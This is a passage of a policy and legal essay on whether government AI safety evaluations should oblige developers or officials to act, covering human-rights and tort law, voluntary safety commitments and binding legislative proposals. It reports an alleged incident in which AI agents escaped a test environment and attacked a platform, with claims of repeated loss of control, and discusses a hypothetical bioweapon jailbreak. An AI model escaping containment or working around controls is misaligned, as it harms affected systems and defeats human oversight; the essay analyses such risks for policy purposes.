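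*Öneryıldız* also sets out a broader duty, which may suit AI better. Governments must regulate dangerous activities, public or private, with rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision that make those involved take practical safety measures. A claimant could argue that releasing a model known to help people make pathogens is a dangerous activity, and that Britain has breached Article 2 by having no law that requires the developer to fix the model. This argument does not depend on an identified victim. The government could reply that it already has laws on terrorism and dangerous pathogens, and that the court gives countries wide discretion in difficult technical fields.

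British judges could do little about such a gap. The Human Rights Act lets people enforce the Convention in British courts, but section 6(6) exempts a government's failure to put a bill before Parliament. A claimant would have to go to the European Court of Human Rights, where Mr Öneryıldız won his case more than eleven years after the explosion.

English negligence law is even less favourable to claimants. The Court of Appeal had earlier rejected the Osmans' negligence claim against the police because of *Hill v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (1988). In that case the House of Lords ruled that the police generally owed no duty of care to potential victims when investigating crime, partly because lawsuits would divert officers from their work. An evaluation body with few staff could make the same argument.

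### American law on failing to act

In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a county had not violated the Constitution by failing to protect a young boy it knew might be a victim of abuse. The Court recounted that county authorities first learned of the possible abuse of Joshua DeShaney in January 1982, when his father's second wife complained to the police. Social workers recorded further suspicious injuries but left him with his father, who in 1984 beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The state's duty to protect someone arises from limits it has placed on that person's freedom, "not from the State's knowledge of the individual's predicament", according to the official summary in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*. A prison, for example, must protect its inmates because they cannot leave.

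This comes close to directly rejecting the argument that knowing of a risk creates a duty to act on it. If someone used the invented model to kill people, the victims' families would have no constitutional claim on the grounds that CAISSI knew about the jailbreak. Some lower courts allow claims when officials have created a danger or made it worse, but testing a private company's model does neither.

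A campaign group might instead ask a court to order an agency to use its powers. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to die by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop states from executing people with drugs not approved for that purpose. The FDA declined, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that an agency has to choose how to spend limited resources, and that its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict. As the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion* explains, a challenger can rebut the presumption if Congress has given the agency guidelines for using its enforcement powers.

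Officials used export controls against Anthropic's models, but no AI-specific statute gives such guidelines for that power. Congress has also exempted actions under the main export-control law from the usual form of judicial review. Officials could therefore restrict one company's model and ignore a more dangerous one without having to justify the difference under that form of review.

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts order an agency to act when it has unlawfully failed to, but the Supreme Court read this power narrowly in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Conservationists complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that Congress had told it to keep suitable for preservation as wilderness. The instruction was mandatory, but it left the bureau to decide how to carry it out. The Court held that judges can intervene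 only when an agency has failed to take a "discrete agency action that it is required to take". By this standard, a statute telling CAISI to protect the public from dangerous models would be almost impossible to enforce in court, while a requirement to send every finding to the developer within ten days would be easy to enforce.

Someone who has already suffered harm might seek damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence claims against the United States but excludes those based on a "discretionary function", even if officials abused their discretion. The exclusion applies if the official had a choice and it was the kind of choice that involves public policy. It would almost certainly cover a decision to keep a jailbreak secret made by weighing public safety against intelligence interests.

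The discretionary-function exception does not protect officials who ignore a specific instruction. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from a vaccine, and his family alleged that officials had licensed it without first receiving test data that the rules required. The Court let the claim proceed. If a statute gave CAISI a ten-day deadline for passing on findings and an official missed it, a victim could overcome the exception, but would still have to show that a private person would be liable for a similar failure under state law.

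### Findings that bind by statute

Under American law, an official finding can create a firm duty to act, and the best-known example comes from climate policy. Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act says the administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "shall" set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in the administrator's judgment, contributes to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The judgment is largely scientific, but once the EPA makes it, the agency must regulate. The Act also lets people sue the agency if it fails to perform a duty that leaves it no discretion.

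In 2003 the EPA refused a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, arguing that it lacked the authority and that regulation would be unwise anyway, partly because it might interfere with foreign policy. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants and that policy objections like these did not justify the refusal. The agency had to decide whether the gases endangered people, or give a reason connected to that question for not deciding. The EPA could still largely choose the timing and content of any standards, so even this duty did not specify how much pollution it had to prevent.

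After the ruling, the EPA could reliably avoid regulating only if it did not issue a finding of danger. The agency e-mailed a draft finding to the White House in December 2007, but officials there refused to open the message, The New York Times reported the following June. The EPA made the finding in 2009, under the next president, and it became the legal basis for vehicle standards under three administrations.

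Because the finding created a duty to regulate, later opponents of those standards had a reason to attack it. The EPA repealed the finding on 12 February 2026, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. EPA head Lee Zeldin complained that the finding had led to "trillions of dollars in regulations", as quoted in The Independent's *Public health, green groups sue EPA over repeal of rule*. The agency mainly argued on legal grounds that the Act does not authorise vehicle standards meant to address global climate change. This allowed it to remove the duty without having to prove that greenhouse gases were harmless.

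Seventeen health and environmental organisations challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington within a week, and a coalition including 24 states followed in March. In June, environmental and health groups also sued over the procedure the agency had used, according to Chemnick's *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (2026). By mid-August the repeal was still in place and the appeals court had not yet set a timetable for arguments on the merits, a delay that Watts Up With That?, a blog critical of climate regulation, complained about in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026).

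An agency can also know of a risk without making the formal finding that would require it to act. In 1977 the FDA proposed withdrawing approval for some uses of penicillin and tetracyclines in animal feed. The law required it to withdraw approval if, after offering a hearing, it found that the evidence no longer showed a drug to be safe. The FDA never held the hearings. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the agency's decision not to proceed with the withdrawals, in a case discussed in the *Harvard Law Review* comment *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*. The judges reasoned that the FDA's earlier concerns did not amount to the formal finding that would have triggered the duty.

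An AI statute modeled on section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act would give companies and politicians the same reason to fight over whether CAISI's director declared a model dangerous. But it would at least create a duty that outsiders could enforce.

### A finding as notice to the developer

A finding may legally affect the company that receives it more than the government that makes it. Someone suing for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their injury. Whether care was reasonable depends partly on which dangers the defendant knew about or should have foreseen. Lawyers call information that alerts someone to a danger "notice".

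In the invented case, the developer might have been able to claim ignorance of the jailbreak before the evaluation body reported it, but not afterwards. If it released the model unchanged and someone used the same jailbreak to make a pathogen, the report would be dated proof that the developer knew. The victims' lawyers would still need to obtain the report, which might be difficult if it was classified.

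Notice does not by itself prove carelessness. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test in 1947, under which a defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm that it would remove, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that fixing the jailbreak would cost $20 million, including the delay, and would cut the chance of a $10 billion outbreak by half a percentage point. The expected saving is $50 million, so releasing the model without the fix would be careless. If the fix cut the chance by only a tenth of a point, the saving would be $10 million and the release would pass the test. A government finding would help a court to estimate P but could not settle it, because the tests do not measure how many people would attempt an attack.

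The uplift trial might also help to prove causation. Of the 30 novices who succeeded with the model, about ten would have succeeded with a search engine alone, so the chance that a successful novice attacker would have failed without the model is 20/30, or 67%. Civil courts normally require more than 50%. If only 18 had succeeded with the model, the figure would be 8/18, or 44%, and the claim might fail. The calculation assumes that the attacker resembled the novices in the trial and that the step they attempted was the one that mattered. The company would also argue that the attacker, not the developer, was responsible. Courts are less receptive to that defence when the crime was foreseeable, and the company would have learned of the risk of this very crime from the finding.

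No court appears to have treated a government AI evaluation as notice of a risk, but several plaintiffs now argue that developers knew of dangers through other sources. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit includes a negligence claim and accuses OpenAI of ignoring safety warnings about ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). In a separate *Complaint* (2026), a San Francisco woman suing as Jane Doe asks a court to make OpenAI act on credible threats and warn people whom its records identify as targets.

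California's suit of 16 November 2026 makes the most detailed argument about foreseeability. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In support, the state alleges that the company:

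- had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade
- ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped
- has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

All of this alleged knowledge came from inside the company, not from a government evaluation. The suit's two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, and it seeks penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on either claim. Because the suit does not claim negligence, a victory for the state would not establish a rule about notice in negligence cases, but it could show how judges regard a developer that tests a model it knows to be dangerous.

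OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can "now" work around technical controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That wording suggests the danger was new. But CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that a spokesperson also objected that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". That objection may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its rivals, but it also makes it harder to call later incidents unforeseeable.

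Some plaintiffs think that the companies' public statements are enough to show they had notice. Public Citizen and three other groups have asked a California court for an injunction against five developers, and Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes at length what the developers' executives have said about the dangers of AI. It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the harm from a catastrophic incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. But a government report on one model and one jailbreak shows a company what to fix, which a general warning that AI could help terrorists does not, so a company that ignored such a report would find it harder to defend its inaction as reasonable.

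### The moral argument from knowledge

People who find these legal results unsatisfying may appeal instead to a moral duty to prevent known dangers. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. His example was a passer-by who could save a child from drowning in a shallow pond and would only get his clothes muddy.

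The principle fits some parts of the invented case well. AISI can tell the developer about the jailbreak with almost no effort, so keeping quiet would be hard to justify. The developer has a stronger duty than the passer-by because it would be introducing the danger, not just failing to remove an existing one. Government testers also know things the public cannot easily find out, so they cannot assume that somebody else will step in.

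But the passer-by knows that the child is drowning and that wading in will probably work. The evaluation body knows that a model could help somebody make a pathogen, but not whether anybody will try or which response would stop them. Delaying the release would also delay whatever good the model might do. Two ministers could both accept Singer's principle and still disagree, because the principle doesn't determine which response is right. One might conclude that the government should press for a delay, and the other that it should spend money on DNA screening and let the release go ahead.

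## The case for a binding response

Two ministers may agree that a dangerous finding calls for action but disagree about which action. If so, they will probably argue about it in the last three weeks before a launch, after the company has announced the date. Supporters of a binding response want a legislature to settle the question earlier by specifying what the company or an official must do if a test gives a certain result.

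### What a test is for

One argument for this comes from decision theory. In the 1960s the American engineer Ronald Howard worked out how much someone facing a decision should pay for information. The answer depends on whether the information could change what they do:

value of a test = expected outcome of choosing after the test − expected outcome of choosing without it

Suppose that the model in the invented case has a 5% chance of being dangerous. In arbitrary units, releasing it on schedule is worth 10 if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and delaying it for repairs is worth 4 either way. Without a test, releasing it is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, slightly more than delaying it. With a perfect test, the developer would release a safe model and delay a dangerous one, which is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7. The test is therefore worth 5.2, though a real test would be worth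 less because it makes mistakes. But if the developer would release the model whatever the result, even a perfect test adds nothing to this decision, because the outcome is worth 4.5 with or without it.

The result might still help someone else, such as a health agency deciding what to stockpile. But the complaint about release still applies to much of what Congress is considering. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) objects that two leading bills, the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act, never require anyone to decide whether to block a model before its public release.

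This argument shows only that somebody must be willing to act on a bad result. An official with complete discretion would be enough if they would use it, so the case for a binding rule depends on reasons to doubt that they would.

### Deciding before the launch

By the time the testers report the jailbreak, the developer in the invented case has told customers when to expect the model, and a rival may be about to launch its own. The losses from a delay are easier to see than the attack it might prevent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks more acute. Officials feel a similar pressure if their government wants its companies to stay ahead of China's.

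Testers may feel pressure too. Rif Saurous of the evaluation non-profit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with companies so that they keep working with the auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

A rule made a year earlier, when nobody knows whose launch it will delay, avoids some of this. It also changes what companies do before any test. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government free to reconsider its policy at every stage can end up worse off than one that has bound itself, because people expect it to change its mind and plan accordingly. A developer that expects officials to relent has little reason to look hard for jailbreaks, but if it knows that an unfixed jailbreak will stop the launch,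 it has a strong reason to find and fix it months in advance, so a rule that worked well might almost never block a model.

Rules set in advance can also protect developers from officials who are too harsh, or who are harsh to only one company. Sexton's example is the June 2026 export-control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, which officials issued after another company reported a jailbreak, not after a systematic evaluation. He questions whether officials would have done the same to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable. In his view, decisions that seem to depend on a company's relationship with the White House also damage public trust in the models that officials clear. Under a written threshold, a company could at least cite a rival's score to challenge unequal treatment in court.

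The obvious objection is that people who write a rule early know less. Amodei used to make this objection. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic supported only transparency laws because it feared that early legislation would impose pointless requirements and miss the real risks. He now thinks the risks are definite enough for binding rules, mainly because of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to computer security. Mythos is good evidence about cyber attacks, but he describes biological risks only as something that "may soon follow", so a legislature would still be writing a rule on biology somewhat early.

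### Harm that nobody can repay

The law usually lets a company sell a product and makes it pay for any harm afterwards. The legal economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that this can fail when the harm is larger than the company's assets. In the earlier negligence example, a $20 million fix cut the chance of a $10 billion outbreak by half a percentage point, for an expected saving of $50 million. A developer worth only $1 billion can't lose more than $1 billion, so the fix saves it $5 million in expectation. If it considers only its own money, it will skip the fix, even though the fix prevents more expected harm than it costs. The largest developers could pay for a $10 billion outbreak, but a severe pandemic can cost trillions, and money can't compensate the people it kills.

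In a later essay, Amodei argued that AI companies need both regulation and liability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees, because he thinks liability alone does not give companies the right incentives.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of safeguards for irreversible release and the lack of a power to stop deployment as separate gaps in British policy.

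Delay can also do irreversible harm. Amodei notes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If a model would speed up medical research, some people may die because it arrives late. But the harm is probably small if the rule holds back one model for 60 days while researchers can use others almost as good. It would be much larger if a rule stopped a whole generation of models for years.

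### Aircraft, medicines and cars

Amodei and Sexton both compare AI with products that governments already check. Sexton lists cars, medicines and nuclear energy. Amodei prefers the comparison with aviation. He thinks officials should block or reverse the release of a model that fails to meet high safety standards, just as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft.

Aircraft and medicines support the argument best. In the United States, the FAA must approve a new airliner's design, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug, before the manufacturer can sell it for general use. If officials do nothing, the product stays off the market. The FDA's inaction on antibiotics in animal feed had the opposite effect, because those drugs were already on sale and stayed there. Under a rule that required approval first, the developer in the invented case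 would have to persuade someone that the model was safe enough, and an official could not avoid a difficult decision by failing to make a finding.

Cars are a weaker example, at least in the United States. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the government tests some of them and orders recalls. Even in aviation, the government has relied heavily on manufacturers. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

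The comparison also leaves out how much better regulators understand aircraft than AI models. They have decades of crash investigations to learn from, while the people testing AI models are still working out how to measure uplift. Sexton concedes that new models appear every few months while the FDA can take years to act. Amodei complains in the same essay that a typical drug spends seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he wants those approvals to go faster. An AI regulator would need the FDA's power to refuse approval, but it would have to decide much faster.

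### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's paper *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2024, describes a simple form for such rules. In an if-then commitment, a company promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay deployment or even development if they are not ready. In one of Karnofsky's examples, a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, and the company would have to make sure that its customers could not easily get that help.

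People who disagree about the risk can still agree on a conditional promise. Someone who thinks models will never help novices make weapons expects the condition never to be met and so should lose nothing by agreeing, while someone who expects such help next year gets a plan for it. The company also has time to build safeguards before it needs them, and it doesn't have to restrict models that turn out to be harmless.

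In the invented case, an if-then commitment might state that if uplift exceeds 15 percentage points, the company will not release the model until expert testers have spent 200 hours trying and failing to break its safeguards. The existing safeguards would fail this test, since the jailbreak took forty hours. A promise that "we will take appropriate action if we see serious risks" would not be an if-then commitment, because it specifies neither the finding nor the action.

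Karnofsky expected such promises to start as voluntary and perhaps become industry standards or law later. Companies have now been making them voluntarily for about three years.

### What became of the voluntary promises

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. METR counted twelve companies with published policies in March 2025. The other eight faced no penalty. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without prompt safety information. Google denied this, and no one was responsible for settling the dispute.

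Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been the best-known if-then commitment since September 2023. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* says the policy requires the company to add safeguards as its models reach specified thresholds. In the original version, Anthropic also promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up.

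In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make CBRN weapons, so it released the model with the stricter protections its policy required, including filters on dangerous biological requests. But about a week earlier it had amended the policy so that the required security standard no longer covered threats from some insiders. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the promise to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if rivals carried on. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, worked on the revision and defended it publicly.

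Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023, the company would deploy a model only if its risk after mitigation was "medium" or lower. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and would itself confirm that the risks had really changed and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

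Both companies weakened the promises that might have let a competitor overtake them and kept ones that didn't carry that risk. This fits the argument that companies left to their own discretion give way under commercial pressure. It also suggests that dishonesty was not the main problem. A company that stops alone may lose its lead without making anyone much safer, so a promise that depends on one company's willingness to stop is weak even when it is sincere. A law that applied to all the competitors in a market would remove that excuse, although it could not reach foreign developers that stay out of the market.

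Unlike a company revising its own rules, a legislature has to change a statute in public, usually over months, and the company whose launch is at stake does not get to decide. A law still might not have held, since legislators weaken rules too, as New York did when it removed the ban from the RAISE Act. Some of the companies' changes may also have been sensible, because the early thresholds were crude and the companies had learned more.

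Newer promises have had similar trouble. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI followed. Anthropic has since started working with such evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement is valuable but has already fallen short of full access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

Enforcing promises that companies write for themselves also gives them a reason to promise less. California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, and Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for that law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can lawfully keep its more ambitious promises in the document that no court will enforce. Supporters of a binding response therefore generally want a public body to set the standards or decide whether a model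 meets them.

### What the proposals would require

Anthropic (2026) published the most detailed industry proposal, its Advanced AI Framework, in June. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four kinds of risk, namely biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. A government agency could seek remedies for any of four violations:

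- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

The remedies are fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse, the agency might have to ask a court to impose them, with provisional measures if a catastrophe is imminent. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and it could act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk.

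That last restriction would protect developers from a hostile official, but it could also stop a well-informed one from acting. If intelligence officers knew that a terrorist group was trying to use the model, and the outside evaluator did not, the agency might have no listed violation to rely on. The hypothetical finding might not qualify either, because it shows uplift and a jailbreak, but the fourth violation requires a conclusion about overall risk. The developer could probably also release the model on schedule, because the framework requires regular outside reviews but does not require one before each launch. Anthropic offers these remedies and limits as options that legislators can combine, and even the strictest version says only that the agency "may" act, not that it must.

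*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally. The last two go beyond release decisions and would limit how fast companies develop models. Mowshowitz supports the first three but asks what would make them effective, since the major developers already test their models and a careless company could write a risk report that technically complied with the law.

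Third Way's rule is the simplest. Developers would have to submit every frontier model for review and could not publicly release any that failed. Sexton would let either CAISI or licensed private auditors decide which models pass. CAISI could use classified information more easily but would be exposed to White House interference. Private auditors would be further from politics, but the companies they audit would pay them. He wants any block on a model to be temporary and, where possible, reversible, and he would give CAISI at least $100 million a year. He does not specify a threshold for failing, so whoever wrote the standards would have to do most of the difficult work.

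Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a milder penalty in a letter to the administration in May 2026. Under the proposal, as CNA reported, large developers would have to pass a review for cyberattack and weapons capabilities to be eligible for federal contracts. The requirement would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. CAISI would lead the work on the requirements, and Congress would create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department. A government can choose its suppliers more easily than it can ban a product, but losing federal contracts may not be much of a threat. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four leading developers were worth up to $200 million each, which is little to a company with billions in revenue, and a developer could still sell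 a model that failed the review to other customers.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that refused to take part or to hand over the information requested could not deploy its model, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if it did. The bill would not block deployment because of a test result, so the developer in the invented case could submit its model, see it perform alarmingly well, and still release it. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress within about a year.

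In Britain, the Commons committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and AISI disagree about safety. According to the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Under the committee's proposal, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks the developer could not control. A significant change in a model's capabilities or safeguards would trigger a new assessment.

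This separation would let AISI remain a helpful tester, since another body would impose the penalties. Companies might still become less willing to cooperate once AISI's findings could stop a launch, which is presumably why the committee also wants a legal right of access to models. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for a new law and a statutory regulator, as ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reported. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's expertise for independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but that offer still relies on companies to cooperate.

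California may move sooner. In November a panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown of a model. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The legislature would first have to pass a law. The invented finding would probably not justify a shutdown order, because nobody has evidence of an imminent attack.

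| Proposal | Trigger | Consequence | Must anyone act on a dangerous result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | One of four violations | Fines, a ban on further models, limits on existing ones | No; the agency "may" |
| Third Way | Failing a mandatory review | No public release | Yes; the reviewer must block the model |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Failing a review | No federal contracts | Yes, but only in procurement |
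| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Refusing to take part in testing | No deployment; at least $1 million a day | No |
| Commons committee | Risks that the developer cannot adequately control | A pause, delay, ban or suspension | The regulator would have the power; ministers would set the limits |
| California panel | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or loss of control | Emergency shutdown | No; officials could choose |

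Most of these proposals would create a power to act, not a duty. Even that would be a large improvement in Britain, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about pressure, because a regulator that may block a launch can also be persuaded not to. Only Third Way's proposal clearly removes that choice for public releases, and it doesn't specify what counts as failing.

### The developers' interest in the rules

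The most detailed of these plans comes from Anthropic, a company that the rules would govern. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the commercial race that Amodei wants to slow, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. When Anthropic published its framework, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that the company would face new accusations of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

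OpenAI has also called for mandatory rules on frontier developers. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* notes that rich companies can afford independent testing far more easily than poorer ones. The revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's proposal partly address this concern by exempting small start-ups. But the heaviest burden would fall on companies just large enough to be covered, which are also the most likely to become serious rivals.

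Some of Anthropic's proposals are hard to explain as self-interest. Fines would rise with global revenue, complying with the rules would not protect a company from lawsuits, and states could keep their own stronger laws unless Congress passed something at least as strict. A rule that applied to every competitor would solve the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for abandoning its promise to pause. The company would gain from that, but so would the public if the thresholds were sensible.

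Any bias is more likely to show in the details than in the general call for regulation. For example, under Anthropic's basic rule, each developer hires its own evaluator, which gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient. Anthropic recognises the risk that companies will shop around for lenient evaluators, and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. The California panel went a little further and asked the state to consider having officials, rather than companies, assign the evaluations.

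## The case for evaluations that inform but do not bind

Most people who oppose letting the government stop releases still want testing. They would have government scientists examine the most capable models and tell developers and defenders what they find, but leave the release decision to the company. Some think American officials have no legal authority to demand more, and others think officials would abuse that authority if they had it. The argument that supporters of a binding response find hardest to answer is that a company will find ways to avoid a thorough test if the results could stop its launch.

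### What the president can require without Congress

In early May 2026, when the White House was considering a review system for new models, Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier asked in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) which law would let the president impose one. Ball had advised the Trump administration on AI, and Frazier directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. They quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because a review system would need stretched readings of these laws, which courts would probably reject.

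Ball and Frazier took the Defense Production Act of 1950 more seriously, because President Biden had relied on it in 2023 for an order on model testing that President Trump later rescinded. Title I lets the president make companies give priority to defence contracts. Title III lets him subsidise the production of critical goods. Title VII lets officials inspect company records and gather other information from industry, mainly to find weak points in supply chains. They concluded that forcing a company to hand over an unreleased model does not fit neatly under any of the three.

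Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found that a model would expose important systems to attack, it would tell CISA, the federal cyber security agency. CISA's director could then decide whether a "specific significant incident" was likely to occur imminently. If so, a federal response fund could pay to help public and private bodies, such as a town council with poor security, find and fix their weaknesses. The developer could still release the model on schedule. Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model like Mythos would probably qualify, because UK AISI had found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours.

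The legal argument applies to the president's power, but Congress could grant the missing power by statute. Ball does not object to all compulsion. At about the same time, he and Ben Buchanan, a former adviser to President Biden, called on Congress to require third-party audits of developers' safety claims, Tom's Hardware reported. If Ball and Frazier are right about the Defense Production Act, American officials can more easily ban some models, as they did with the export controls of June 2026, than examine them.

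Ball and Frazier expect companies to volunteer for government testing for two reasons. No company wants to be blamed for attacks made with a model it withheld from government testers, and a voluntary scheme is "most likely to keep a mandatory one off the table". The second reason depends on the threat of mandatory testing, so it would disappear if Congress permanently ruled that out.

### A veto as political leverage

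Two days later, Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objected to government approval of model releases even if it were legal (*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, 2026). He argues that if a company can't earn revenue from a model until officials approve it, they can demand concessions in return. One administration might ask for proof that a model will not help build a cyber weapon, and a later one might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

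Loesel's example of this drift is China. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it added security assessments for generative AI services open to the public. He says regulators then started withholding approval until a model satisfied them ideologically, which turned registration into licensing.

China's experience is weak evidence of what would happen in the United States, because its government already censored the internet and no independent court could stop it. American agencies have approved aircraft and medicines for decades without becoming censors. But a chatbot mostly produces text, including answers to questions about the president, so an official who can delay its release has more to gain from bargaining over what it says than FAA officials ever had from bargaining over aircraft. The worry about censorship is therefore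 more serious for AI than for the products Amodei and Sexton compare it with.

Officials would still have this leverage if testers had no veto. They used general powers, not a testing law, to blacklist Anthropic over its limits on military use and to put export controls on Fable 5. A testing statute with written thresholds would therefore protect companies from favouritism only if it also limited how officials use those powers.

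In August 2026, five Democratic senators asked President Trump to work with Congress on permanent testing and criticised "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump advisers* (2026).

Politicians can also pressure a tester that has no veto. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI's previous head lost the job after four days amid White House concern about ties to Anthropic. Officials have less reason to interfere with a report that cannot stop a launch, but they may still care about its findings on a company they favour or dislike.

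### Old thresholds and foreign models

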